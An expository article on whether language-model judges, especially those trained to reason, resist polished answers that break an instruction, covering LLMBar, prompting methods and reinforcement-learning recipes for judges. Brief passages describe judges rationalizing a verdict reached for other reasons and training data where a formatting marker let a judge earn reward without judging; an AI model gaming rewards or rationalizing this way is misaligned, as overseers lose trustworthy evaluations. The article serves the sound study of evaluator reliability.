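# Do judges trained to reason resist polished answers that break the instruction?

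## The test pair, the judge and the two rival predictions

A language-model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. It receives an instruction and one or more answers, and it returns a score or names the better answer. Developers use judges to rank models, pick the best of several drafts and train new models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. A well-known weakness of judges is that they often prefer a polished answer that ignores part of the instruction to a plainer answer that obeys it. Since 2024, developers have also had access to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some teams now train such models specifically to judge. It isn't obvious whether the extra reasoning leads a judge to check the instruction more carefully or gives it better arguments for the more impressive answer.

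### What a judge does

Human verdicts are the traditional gold standard, but they cost too much to collect at scale, so developers use judges instead. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hard answer pairs, notes that a judge can rank finished models, supply the reward signal during training, or choose among candidate answers when a model is in use. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues call the judge a standard tool. A judge's errors matter more when it is used for training, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where reasoning judges provide the signal for training other models. If such a judge overrates a certain kind of answer, training pushes the new model towards writing it.

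In pairwise judging, the prompt contains the instruction and two labelled answers, and the judge has to pick one. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it, and the developer compares the scores afterwards. Researchers still compare the two formats, as *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does for judges that grade research agents. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. When they asked ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 9, it gave both answers the same score on 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the subset and the prompt. GPT-4 did about equally well in either format. Pairwise judging prevents such ties, but the verdict may depend on which answer comes first.

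### A pair about rivers, and 419 others

Suppose a user writes, "Name three rivers in France. Give only the names." One model answers, "Loire, Seine, Rhône." Another puts the same names in bold under a heading and adds a sentence on each, correctly stating that the Loire is the longest river in the country, the Seine runs through Paris, and the Rhône comes down from the Swiss Alps.

The instruction contains three constraints, meaning requirements that one can check separately: the answer must have three items, they must be rivers in France, and nothing may accompany the names. The second answer breaks only the last. Its advantage is polish, meaning qualities such as length, detail, tone and formatting that impress a reader without fulfilling the instruction, so the correct verdict is still the bare list. An off-instruction pair is two such answers to the same instruction, a plainer one that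 follows it and a more polished one that does not.

The standard collection of such pairs is LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues released in October 2023. Each of its 419 entries has an instruction, two answers and a label for the answer that objectively follows the instruction better. A hundred entries, the Natural set, come from existing preference data after heavy filtering. The other 319 are adversarial entries, in four subsets, that Zeng and colleagues built to mislead a judge.

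| Subset | Pairs | Where the off-instruction answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | The dataset's own answer to a similar instruction |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, under orders to sound right and be unhelpful |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

The largest subset, Neighbor, best shows how a polished answer comes to break the instruction. One of its pairs started from the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4."

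1. A program searches the same dataset for the instruction most similar to the original, subject to a ceiling on similarity so that the two remain different tasks. With *I* for the original instruction, *D* for the dataset and ε for the ceiling, the neighbor *I′* is

$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \varepsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

   where sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences. For the cube, the search returned the question of how one calculates the surface area of a cube in general.

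2. A weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answers the original instruction. It wrote "144".

3. The answer to the neighbor comes ready-made from the dataset, where a stronger writer had produced it: an OpenAI model, ChatGPT or a human, depending on the dataset. Here it was a full explanation ending in the formula 6*s*².

4. The researchers set both answers under the original instruction. The explanation reads better, and it never gives the number that the user asked for.

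The answers thus differ in polish because their writers differ, and one fails to follow the instruction because the instructions were switched. This avoids having to ask a model for a deceptive answer, which is hard to get. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for such answers in the GPTOut subset, most attempts were either correct or obviously wrong.

The researchers then filtered out pairs that were too easy. Four judges based on ChatGPT, each with a different prompt, compared every candidate pair in both orders, which yielded eight verdicts. If more than half were right, the researchers dropped the pair. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and repaired or discarded the flawed ones. In the cube example, the weak model's answer of 144 was itself wrong, so they changed it to 96.

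LLMBar's filter kept only adversarial pairs that a 2023 ChatGPT model had misjudged, so ChatGPT's poor results on them are partly due to how the pairs were chosen. For the same reason, the adversarial set can't be used to estimate how often judges err in ordinary use.

People find the pairs easy to judge. Zeng and colleagues sampled 80 pairs and gave each to two members of the team who had not curated the set. The two agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones, or 94% overall. The sample is small, and the annotators were experts who knew what the benchmark was for. Still, agreement was much higher than on two earlier sets, AlpacaFarm (66%) and MT-Bench (63%), where the label often reflects taste.

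The rivers pair is a slightly cleaner test than most of LLMBar. In the cube example the polished answer addresses the wrong question, whereas the answer with the river descriptions addresses the right question but breaks an explicit rule. Zeng and colleagues built a small extra set, outside the 419 pairs, that is closer to the rivers case. They took a weak and a strong answer to an ordinary instruction, used a program to find a lexical requirement that only the weak answer met, and added it to the instruction as the first priority. GPT-4 scored barely above chance on this set, even with their best prompt.

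### Accuracy, chance and agreement

Zeng and colleagues show each pair to a judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. A judge that chose at random would score 50% on each measure. A judge that always chose the first answer would also have 50% accuracy, but its positional agreement would be zero.

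High positional agreement does not prove that a judge is good. With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT had an accuracy of 17.9% on the Neighbor subset and a positional agreement of 73.1%. Over 134 pairs, those percentages imply that ChatGPT was right in both orders on 6 pairs, gave conflicting verdicts on 36, and was wrong in both orders on 92. A judge that follows polish will be very consistent, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is more polished.

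Some researchers therefore score more strictly. Li and colleagues count a judge as robust to position only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, and Tan and colleagues treat contradictory verdicts as errors. Under that rule, the coin-tossing judge's score falls from 50% to 25%, and ChatGPT's score on Neighbor would fall from 17.9% to 4.5%. Scores under the stricter rule can't be compared directly with scores under the looser one.

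When a paper gives no LLMBar result, a RewardBench score can often be used instead. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which rate answers during training. Its Chat Hard category contains all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 pairs from MT-Bench, 456 in total. LLMBar thus makes up 92% of the category, and its adversarial pairs alone make up 70%. Random guessing would again score 50%.

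The proxy is usable but imperfect. A Chat Hard average can hide failure on the pairs of interest. The reward model Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 57.2% on the whole category, with 91% on the natural pairs and 31.3% on Neighbor. Lambert and colleagues also note that in some adversarial pairs the two answers have much the same style and differ only slightly in subject. A judge can fail such a pair by missing the difference in subject, even if polish has no effect on its choice.

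### Whether the richer answer is ever the right one

All of this assumes that following the instruction matters more than polish. Tan and colleagues explicitly defend this order. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and consider style only when choosing between answers that pass both checks. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. Their benchmark, JudgeBench, tests the second check, correctness. Each of its 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, which keeps style roughly constant, so a judge can score higher on JudgeBench without getting better at resisting polish.

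One can object that users don't always want what they literally asked for. Someone who asks for three rivers may be glad to learn that one of them runs through Paris. A longer answer can also be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 25 pairs in which one answer is a mechanically cut-off version of the other, and the judge should choose the longer one. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, but it also lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the factors to consider. A judge that picks the answer that describes the rivers is therefore following part of that prompt.

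The objection is reasonable when the instruction doesn't specify how much detail to give. If the user had written only "Name three rivers in France", a preference for the descriptions would be defensible, and the rule in Zeng and colleagues' improved prompt that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for would seem pedantic. The objection is much weaker once the user adds "Give only the names", because the only purpose of that sentence is to exclude the descriptions. The user may well have a practical reason for excluding them, such as a program that reads the list. Zeng and colleagues also discarded or rewrote pairs in which the preference was a matter of taste, for example when annotators happened to prefer one of two equally good yes-or-no questions. The objection therefore applies more to individual pairs in LLMBar than to the benchmark as a whole.

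### Where the reasoning comes from

"A judge that reasons" can mean quite different things, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

LLMBar's simplest prompt asks the judge for only its choice, while a variant asks for a brief explanation first. An ordinary chat model that writes such a prompted explanation is still a plain judge, because it was not trained to reason at length. Asking for an explanation did not help on the adversarial pairs, and Zeng and colleagues noted that the explanations were often more biased towards superficial quality.

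Developers train general reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, to produce a long chain of reasoning, chiefly for problems other than judging. When used as judges, these models are reasoning judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares "thinking" with "non-thinking" models as judges and favors the thinking ones. The usual labels in the literature can obscure the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, groups DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with GPT-3.5-Turbo as "prompted" judges, because they all judge from a prompt alone.

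A judge-trained model is a reasoning judge that was trained on the task of judging. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *JudgeLRM* (2025) applies this method to small models. The category excludes older specialized judges such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, which learned to judge by imitating existing judgments, without a long chain of reasoning.

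A reasoning judge usually differs from a plain one in other ways too, such as being newer, larger or better trained overall. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models within the same family for this reason.

### How a judge gets the rivers wrong

Suppose a judge prefers the answer with the descriptions. Its written reasoning might be that both answers name three French rivers and the second adds helpful context, with no mention of the words "only the names". This is a missed violation, because the judge did not detect that the answer broke a constraint. Alternatively, the reasoning might include the fact that the user asked for names alone, but conclude that the second answer is better overall because the descriptions are short, accurate and useful. This is an outweighed violation, because the judge detected the broken constraint but gave polish more weight.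 Both errors produce the same verdict and have the same effect on accuracy, but they need different remedies. A checklist of constraints might fix missed violations, while outweighed violations call for a rule about what takes precedence.

Reasoning is a rationalization when it justifies a verdict that something else produced. Suppose the bold type and the heading tipped the judge towards the second answer, and the judge then wrote that a bare list leaves the reader unsure which rivers are meant. The wording would not reveal what caused the verdict. To find out, an experimenter has to change something, for instance by removing the formatting while keeping the content that the judge cited, and see whether the verdict changes. The reasoning behind a missed or an outweighed violation may also be a rationalization, and so may the reasoning behind a correct verdict.

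Measuring the quality of a judge's reasons does not settle the question. Li and colleagues had a separate model check whether a judge's rationale named the relevant error or merely restated the verdict. On their hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44.4%. But they checked only the rationales for correct verdicts, and a rationale can name the relevant error without having influenced the decision.

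### Checking or advocacy

One hypothesis is that reasoning makes the judge check each answer against the instruction. The judge restates the instruction, breaks it into constraints and compares each answer with each constraint, so "Give only the names" gets its own line and is hard to overlook. The case for judge-trained models rests on a version of this idea. *JudgeLRM* argues that judging needs strong reasoning and sets out to train it. If the hypothesis is right, a reasoning judge should beat a plain judge of the same family on off-instruction pairs, mostly because it misses fewer violations. Its verdict should also depend on the constraint, so deleting "Give only the names" from the instruction should make the judge much more likely to choose the descriptions.

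The rival hypothesis is that the judge forms a preference for the polished answer early, then uses its reasoning to justify that preference. A better reasoner would produce a more convincing justification. If so, accuracy on off-instruction pairs should stay flat or fall as the reasoning gets longer. Positional agreement could still rise, as it would for any judge that settles more firmly on the polished answer. Deleting the constraint should change the judge's arguments but not its verdict.

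Higher overall accuracy would not show which hypothesis is right, since a reasoning judge may do better on mathematics simply by solving the problem itself. Both hypotheses could also be true. A judge that reasons for longer might notice the broken constraint but then decide that the answer's other qualities outweigh it. Accuracy would then hardly change, and one would have to read the reasoning for each pair to see that the judge now notices violations it used to miss.

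## When an ordinary judge is asked to explain before it decides

In a 2023 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse on the adversarial pairs of LLMBar when it explained before deciding. The suspicion that judges use reasoning mainly to justify the more impressive answer goes back to this comparison. GPT-4 was tested with two prompts that shared the same rules, the first of which was to put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while the other asked for a brief explanation first and told the judge not to name a winner until the end.

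| Subset | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, explanation first | Positional agreement, verdict only | Positional agreement, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 78.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| GPTInst | 86.4% | 83.2% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| GPTOut | 77.7% | 74.5% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Manual | 80.4% | 73.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial average | 80.8% | 76.6% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| Natural | 95.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

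Accuracy fell on every subset, most of all on Manual. This contradicted common belief, since writing out the reasoning usually helps a model with hard problems. Zeng and colleagues attributed the drop to a bias towards superficial quality that they had noticed in the explanations.

The judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so we can infer little about current judges from the figures. The explanation offered with them is still one of the two hypotheses at issue, but the figures support it less well than one might expect.

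### Did the explanations favor polish?

The remark about surface quality is based on inspecting the explanations, and Zeng and colleagues do not report how many leaned towards polish. Inspection is also a weak test, because a judge that has picked the polished answer for any reason, including its position, still has to praise something about it, and polish is its main strength.

The effect is also fairly small. GPT-4 gave 638 verdicts on the adversarial pairs under each prompt. The percentages work out to 517 correct verdicts without an explanation and 492 with one, or 25 fewer.

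Without an explanation, GPT-4 was right in both orders on 246 pairs, gave conflicting verdicts on 25, and was wrong in both orders on 48. When it explained first, the counts were 228, 36 and 55. Of the net loss of 18 correct pairs, 11 became pairs on which the verdict depended on which answer came first, and 7 became wrong in both orders. If explaining had simply persuaded the judge to prefer the polished answer, most of the 18 should have become wrong in both orders. The results on the Manual set fit that possibility best, since the number of conflicting pairs stayed at 8 and three pairs went from right in both orders to wrong in both. But agreement also fell on the Natural set, where no answer was designed to mislead the judge.

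Zeng and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other judges, all from 2023, and the results make the polish account look even weaker. Positional agreement fell for all five. PaLM 2's accuracy dropped from 65.2% to 55.1%, and its agreement from 72.1% to 39.6%. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat started well below chance and improved slightly, from 37.1% to 39.0%, while its agreement fell from 72.0% to 50.6%. A judge that goes only by order scores 50%, so order-dependence moves accuracy towards 50% from above or below. Five of the six judges, including GPT-4, moved towards 50% when they explained. The exception was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which fell from 40.5% to 36.3%, as it would if explaining had made it favour polished answers more.

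A further experiment suggests that GPT-4 could recover much of the accuracy it had lost. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, explaining its verdict each time. It read both explanations and decided again only when the two verdicts conflicted. Its average accuracy on the adversarial subsets rose back to 80.1%.

Whether explaining helps also depends on the task. On an extra set of pairs about two-digit addition, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 84.3% when it explained first, presumably because it could hardly discuss a sum without adding the numbers. On the extra pairs with lexical constraints, the ones closest to "Give only the names", its accuracy fell from 46.6% to 40.4%. A judge can comment briefly on two answers without checking a constraint of that kind.

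The 2023 result is compatible with rationalization, but a more mundane account fits most of it at least as well: short explanations made verdicts less stable in models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. The data can't distinguish between these accounts for GPT-4, because that takes experiments that intervene on the reasoning itself. They also don't cover judges that reason for thousands of words.

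### What the better prompts make the judge do

Three other additions to the prompt did help, and two of them also make the judge write something before it decides.

The set of rules itself helped most. When GPT-4 gave verdicts without explanations, it averaged 73.1% on the adversarial subsets without the rules and 80.8% with them. On Neighbor, the rules raised its score from 64.2% to 78.7%. The rules specify what takes precedence, so they address cases where a judge lets an answer's other qualities outweigh a violation.

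In the second method, self-generated metrics, the judge is first given only the instruction and writes up to three questions for assessing an answer. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's questions were whether the output gives exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it avoids any additional information or advice. The judge is then given the two answers along with its questions. For the rivers pair, a question like the third would check for "only the names", and the judge would write it before it was given any attractive descriptions. With metrics added to the rules, the average was 82.0%.

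The third method has the judge answer the instruction itself before it sees the candidates, then use that answer as a reference. A judge that has calculated the cube's surface area as 96 is less likely to prefer an explanation that never gives a number. This method raised the average to 82.6%, and combining it with metrics raised it to 82.8%. The combination produced a large gain on sums in base 9, where GPT-4 scored 21.3% when it gave only a verdict, 22.2% with an explanation, and 93.5% with metrics and a reference.

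Polish can't influence the metrics or the reference, because the judge writes them before reading either answer. The judge writes a free-form explanation after reading both answers, and may focus on whatever stands out. Prompts from 2026 take the first approach further by having the judge plan its evaluation.

Once the rules were in place, metrics and reference together added only two points. On GPTOut, they lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 72.3%. One pair from that subset shows how this might happen. The user asks for a nickname. The better answer first asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the worse one offers the nickname "Nickname". A judge that had written down "Does the output provide a nickname?" would choose the worse answer. Part of the reference method's gain could also come from resemblance, because Zeng and colleagues told the model to write its reference concisely, and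 a concise reference will often look more like the plain answer.

### The same prompts on 25 models

A result from a handful of judges might not hold for others. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of prompting a judge on 25 open-source models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3.1 405B, with LLMBar's adversarial pairs as one of four datasets. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this evidence is also dated, but it is much broader. The prompts included those of Zeng and colleagues, so readers can set the two studies side by side, as long as they compare figures only within a column.

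| What the judge does, with the rules in the prompt | GPT-4, adversarial average | 25 models, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a bare verdict | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| Explains first | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| Explains in both orders, then settles conflicts | 80.1% | 54.4% |
| Writes metrics first | 82.0% | 56.2% |
| Writes a reference answer first | 82.6% | 57.5% |
| Writes both | 82.8% | 58.3% |

GPT-4's loss from explaining disappears in the wider sample, but explaining doesn't help either. Over all four datasets, explaining first was slightly but significantly worse than a bare verdict, at 65.6% against 66.2%. Having the judge write nine explanations and take a majority vote only matched the bare verdict. Metrics and references, however, again helped significantly on the adversarial pairs.

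The average of 53.5% includes some very weak judges, several of them below chance, but there is no sign here that explaining first helps stronger models. With the best model for each prompt, Liu and colleagues got 82.8% on the adversarial pairs when the judge explained first and 83.1% when it gave only a verdict.

The best prompt on these pairs, at 61.8%, did ask for reasoning, but it had the judge analyze each answer alone before comparing them. This presumably helps because a judge looking at one answer can measure it only against the instruction. On a dataset of summaries written to specification, the same prompt did worse than one asking only for a verdict, so it doesn't help in every case.

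Liu and colleagues also describe an explanation that failed. The instruction was to find the most common word in a short sentence about humans. One answer named "from", "a" and "perspective", which each occur twice. The other named "humans" and falsely claimed that it appears twice, when it appears once. Llama 3 70B, asked to explain first, missed the false claim. The error came from explaining without counting, not from arguing for a more impressive answer, and it resembles the missed violations on off-instruction pairs. This is only one example, from LLMBar's Natural set, and the study does not count such cases.

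The study also contains an early hint that training may matter more than prompting. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, scored 88.6% on the adversarial pairs when prompted for only a verdict, while GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 84.5%. However, the two models differ in much besides reasoning, and o1-mini did worse on the Natural pairs, scoring 92.5% against GPT-4o's 97.5%.

### More consistent is not the same as harder to fool

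The main evidence for prompted explanations concerns consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, taking every pair in both orders and allowing ties. They used no labels, and their main measure was instability, or how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. The standard prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a follow-up asked for the verdict alone.

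When the six answers came from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable without the explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, instability rose from 22.1% to 36.4%. Feng and colleagues conclude that explaining is a necessary sanity check in clear-cut comparisons. When all six answers came from a single model and were much closer in quality, seven judges became less stable without the explanation and six became more stable. Instability rose from 41.3% to 64.9% for Qwen3-30B and fell from 46.7% to 34.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

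Two details make this less relevant to off-instruction pairs. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before they answer whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation, so for them the follow-up removed only the visible summary. The benefit is also missing on questions that test precise instruction following, the category that matters most here. Seven of the thirteen judges were more stable without the explanation on these questions, for both easy and hard comparisons.

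Even a clear gain in stability wouldn't settle whether explanations help a judge resist polish, since a judge that always follows polish is consistent too. Let *d* be how far a judge leans towards the plain answer after weighing the contents of both, so that *d* is negative if it leans towards the polished one. Let *b* be its pull towards whichever answer comes first. The judge picks the plain answer when *d* + *b* > 0 if that answer comes first, and when *d* − *b* > 0 if it comes second. Leaving ties and random variation aside,

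$$\text{same verdict in both orders} \iff |d| > |b|, \qquad \text{right in both orders} \iff d > |b|.$$

A judge's consistency therefore depends on how strongly it favors one answer, while its accuracy also depends on which answer it favors. As its preference for polished answers weakens, its verdicts may at first become less consistent even as they become more accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that made judges more consistent but less accurate on the adversarial pairs. It had the judge compare the answers on several aspects of quality, such as accuracy and fluency, in separate passes before deciding. Agreement between the two answer orders, corrected for chance, rose from 47.3 to 51.9, while accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.3%. On LLMBar's Natural pairs, the same prompt had the best accuracy of all fifteen prompts. Where polish and the instruction conflicted, the extra analysis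 steered the judges towards polish, probably because polished answers do well on most of the aspects. This is better evidence for the suspicion of 2023 than the GPT-4 result that started it, although it concerns what the prompt told the judges to think about more than the act of explaining.

Feng and colleagues find that judges that score higher on their instability measure also tend to make more errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the thirteen judges. But that correlation compares different models under one prompt, and more capable models tend to be both steadier and harder to fool. It doesn't show that a prompt that makes a given model steadier will also make it harder to fool.

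## How judges are trained to reason

Since 2025, several teams have trained models, rather than just prompting them, to reason about a pair of answers before choosing one, mostly with reinforcement learning. The reward depends mainly on the verdict, not the reasoning behind it, so whether a judge learns to check instructions depends heavily on the pairs it trains on.

### One training step on the rivers pair

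The developer starts with a pair of answers whose winner is known, such as the rivers pair, where the bare list wins. A training step then goes as follows.

1. The judge reads the instruction and both answers and writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. It picks its words with some randomness, so the chains differ.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label. In the simplest scheme, a right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
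3. The program calculates how much better or worse each chain did than the rest of its group. This is the chain's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of the words in chains with a positive advantage and lowers it for chains with a negative one. Built-in limits keep each update small.

The usual algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For a group of *G* chains with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, give the advantage of chain *i* as

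$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the judge writes four chains about the rivers.

| Chain | What the reasoning contains | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the constraints and notes that the descriptions break "Give only the names" | Bare list | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Finds both answers accurate and the first easier to read | Bare list | 1 | +0.58 |
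| 3 | Finds both answers accurate and the second more informative | Descriptions | 0 | −1.73 |
| 4 | Quotes "Give only the names" and rejects the second answer | Bare list | 1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.43. A right verdict is 0.25 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.58. The wrong one is 0.75 below the mean, so its advantage is −1.73.

Chain 2 never mentions the constraint, yet it gets exactly as much credit as the two chains that check it. Training may even reinforce its words more strongly. Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO averages the update over the words in each chain, so if chain 2 is a quarter as long as chain 1, each of its words gets four times the weight.

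The usual defence is that such luck averages out, which is true as long as checking the instruction predicts the winner better than simpler habits do across the training pairs. In that case, a judge that prefers whatever is easier to read will be right about the rivers but wrong about many other pairs, so a judge that checks the instruction will collect more reward over time. Chen and colleagues found a large set of pairs where a simpler habit would predict the winner at least as well. In about 30% of the Skywork preference collection, every losing answer contained a particular chat-formatting marker and no winning answer did. They removed those pairs because a judge could have earned full reward on them by looking for the marker.

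Under this formula, the judge would learn nothing from an off-instruction pair that it always gets wrong. If all four chains had chosen the descriptions, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero.

### Five recipes

EvalPlanner, the earliest of the five methods compared here, trains the judge offline, on a stored set of reasoning chains rather than on chains it writes during training. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a Llama model write five evaluation plans for each instruction and carry out each plan eight times, four in each order of the answers. The model first imitated chains that had reached the right verdict, then went through two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

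Saha and colleagues say that this improves both the plans and their execution. But as they define the DPO data, the right and the wrong chain in each comparison share the same plan. With *z* for the plan, *e*ᶜ for the execution that led to the right verdict and *e*ʳ for the one that led to the wrong verdict, DPO works on the difference

$$\log \pi(z, e^c) - \log \pi(z, e^r) = \log \pi(e^c \mid z) - \log \pi(e^r \mid z)$$

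where π is the probability that the judge assigns, given the instruction and the answers. The plan's own probability cancels out. DPO can therefore teach the judge to carry out a given plan better, but any improvement in the plans has to come from the imitation stage or as a side effect.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to the training pairs from EvalPlanner, which makes the two methods easy to compare. In RM-R1, the judge first imitates about 8,700 reasoning chains written by stronger models, then undergoes reinforcement learning on another 64,000 pairs. Some RM-R1 judges skip the imitation stage because they start from models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. *JudgeLRM* uses reinforcement learning alone. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) begins with only 707 chains from DeepSeek-R1, on pairs selected partly because a judge had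 got them wrong at least once in three attempts.

| Judge | Base models | Training pairs | Where the losing answer comes from | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | 22,000 | An altered instruction, or a failed attempt at a maths problem | Chains with the right verdict |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | The same 22,000 | As for EvalPlanner | The right verdict, in one variant for both answer orders |
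| RM-R1 | Qwen 2.5, 7B to 32B | About 72,000 | Public preference collections, including code with planted bugs | The right verdict |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | 100,000 | Whichever answer GPT-4 scored lower | Scores close to GPT-4's, in the right format |
| Think-J | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B | About 9,800 in the main version | The less preferred answer in existing data | The right verdict, format and strength of preference |

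### What earns the reward

J1 gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while RM-R1 gives 1 and −1. This difference doesn't change the advantages under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantages are 0.58 for each right verdict and −1.73 for the wrong one, the same as with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1.

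In one of J1's ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time), Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Their 8B judge rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that Saha and colleagues built to test constraint checking. If J1 uses the standard formula, the penalty should have had almost no effect, so differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs. Differences of a few points in other ablations need the same caution.

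J1 also has a reward for consistency across the two answer orders. The judge sees each pair in both orders and receives a reward of 1 only if it is right both times, so consistently choosing the more polished answer earns nothing when that answer is wrong. On PPE Correctness, a large set of pairs with verifiable answers, this reward cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs on which the 8B judge was right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. J1's headline scores come from the version trained on both orders without this reward.

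The reward in *JudgeLRM* is more complicated, because the judge has to score each answer from 1 to 10. The judge gets 1 point for correct formatting and 2 more for ranking the answers in the same order as GPT-4, but loses 1.5 for the wrong order. If the order is right, it can also get up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's, and 0.2 for a gap between its scores at least as wide as GPT-4's. Suppose GPT-4 had given the bare list 9 and the descriptions 5. A judge that gave them 9 and 5 would get 4.2 points, one that gave them 8 and 6 would get 3.6, and one that gave them 6 and 8 would get −0.5.

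But GPT-4 might have scored them the other way round. The judge would then earn the full 4.2 by also preferring the descriptions, and would lose half a point if it checked "Give only the names" and ranked the bare list first. The training prompt makes this more likely to go unnoticed, since its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Removing the terms for closeness and gap lowered the 7B judge's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 75.1 to 70.4 on PandaLM, a test set with human labels. Those terms evidently help the judge match human preferences in general, but this is weak evidence about pairs where polish and the instruction conflict.

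Think-J combines a reward for the right verdict with a penalty of 0.5 for bad formatting and a term for preference strength. The judge rates how much better the winner is on a scale of 1 to 3, and the reward compares this rating with a label. Without the formatting penalty, the 32B judge's score on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category that consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, fell from 83.2% to 71.3%, below the untrained model's 74.0%. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Whitehouse and colleagues saw such an effect from format rewards. A judge's score on off-instruction pairs can thus depend on training details unrelated to whether it reads the instruction.

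### What the judges learn to write

All the methods produce reasoning that looks like checking. J1 prompts the judge to write criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer, and the trained judges also re-examine whether an answer is correct. Their reasoning settles at around 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for a reasoning model. Prompting the judge instead to write a plan and then carry it out made little difference. The 8B judge scored 85.8% overall on RewardBench, compared with 85.7% with the original prompt.

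One of EvalPlanner's published examples closely resembles the rivers pair. The instruction gives a short text about a pub and asks for only its name and type, in a set format. One answer supplies the two items, and the other adds the location and price range. EvalPlanner's plan includes a step that checks for information the user didn't request, and the judge rejects the longer answer for that reason. Saha and colleagues selected this single example, but it shows that a trained judge can catch this kind of violation and act on it. The model wrote its training plans from the instruction alone, but the finished judge has both answers in its prompt when it starts planning, so a polished answer could influence what it plans to check.

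RM-R1 first classifies the task. For a problem in mathematics or code, it writes its own solution before comparing the answers. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies them, and then compares the answers item by item. Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. An earlier version of the judge, trained by reinforcement learning alone, preferred a bare list and wrote that the other answer's explanation of the disease might be unnecessary. RM-R1 chose the answer with the explanation because the bare list included symptoms that are not typical of the disease.

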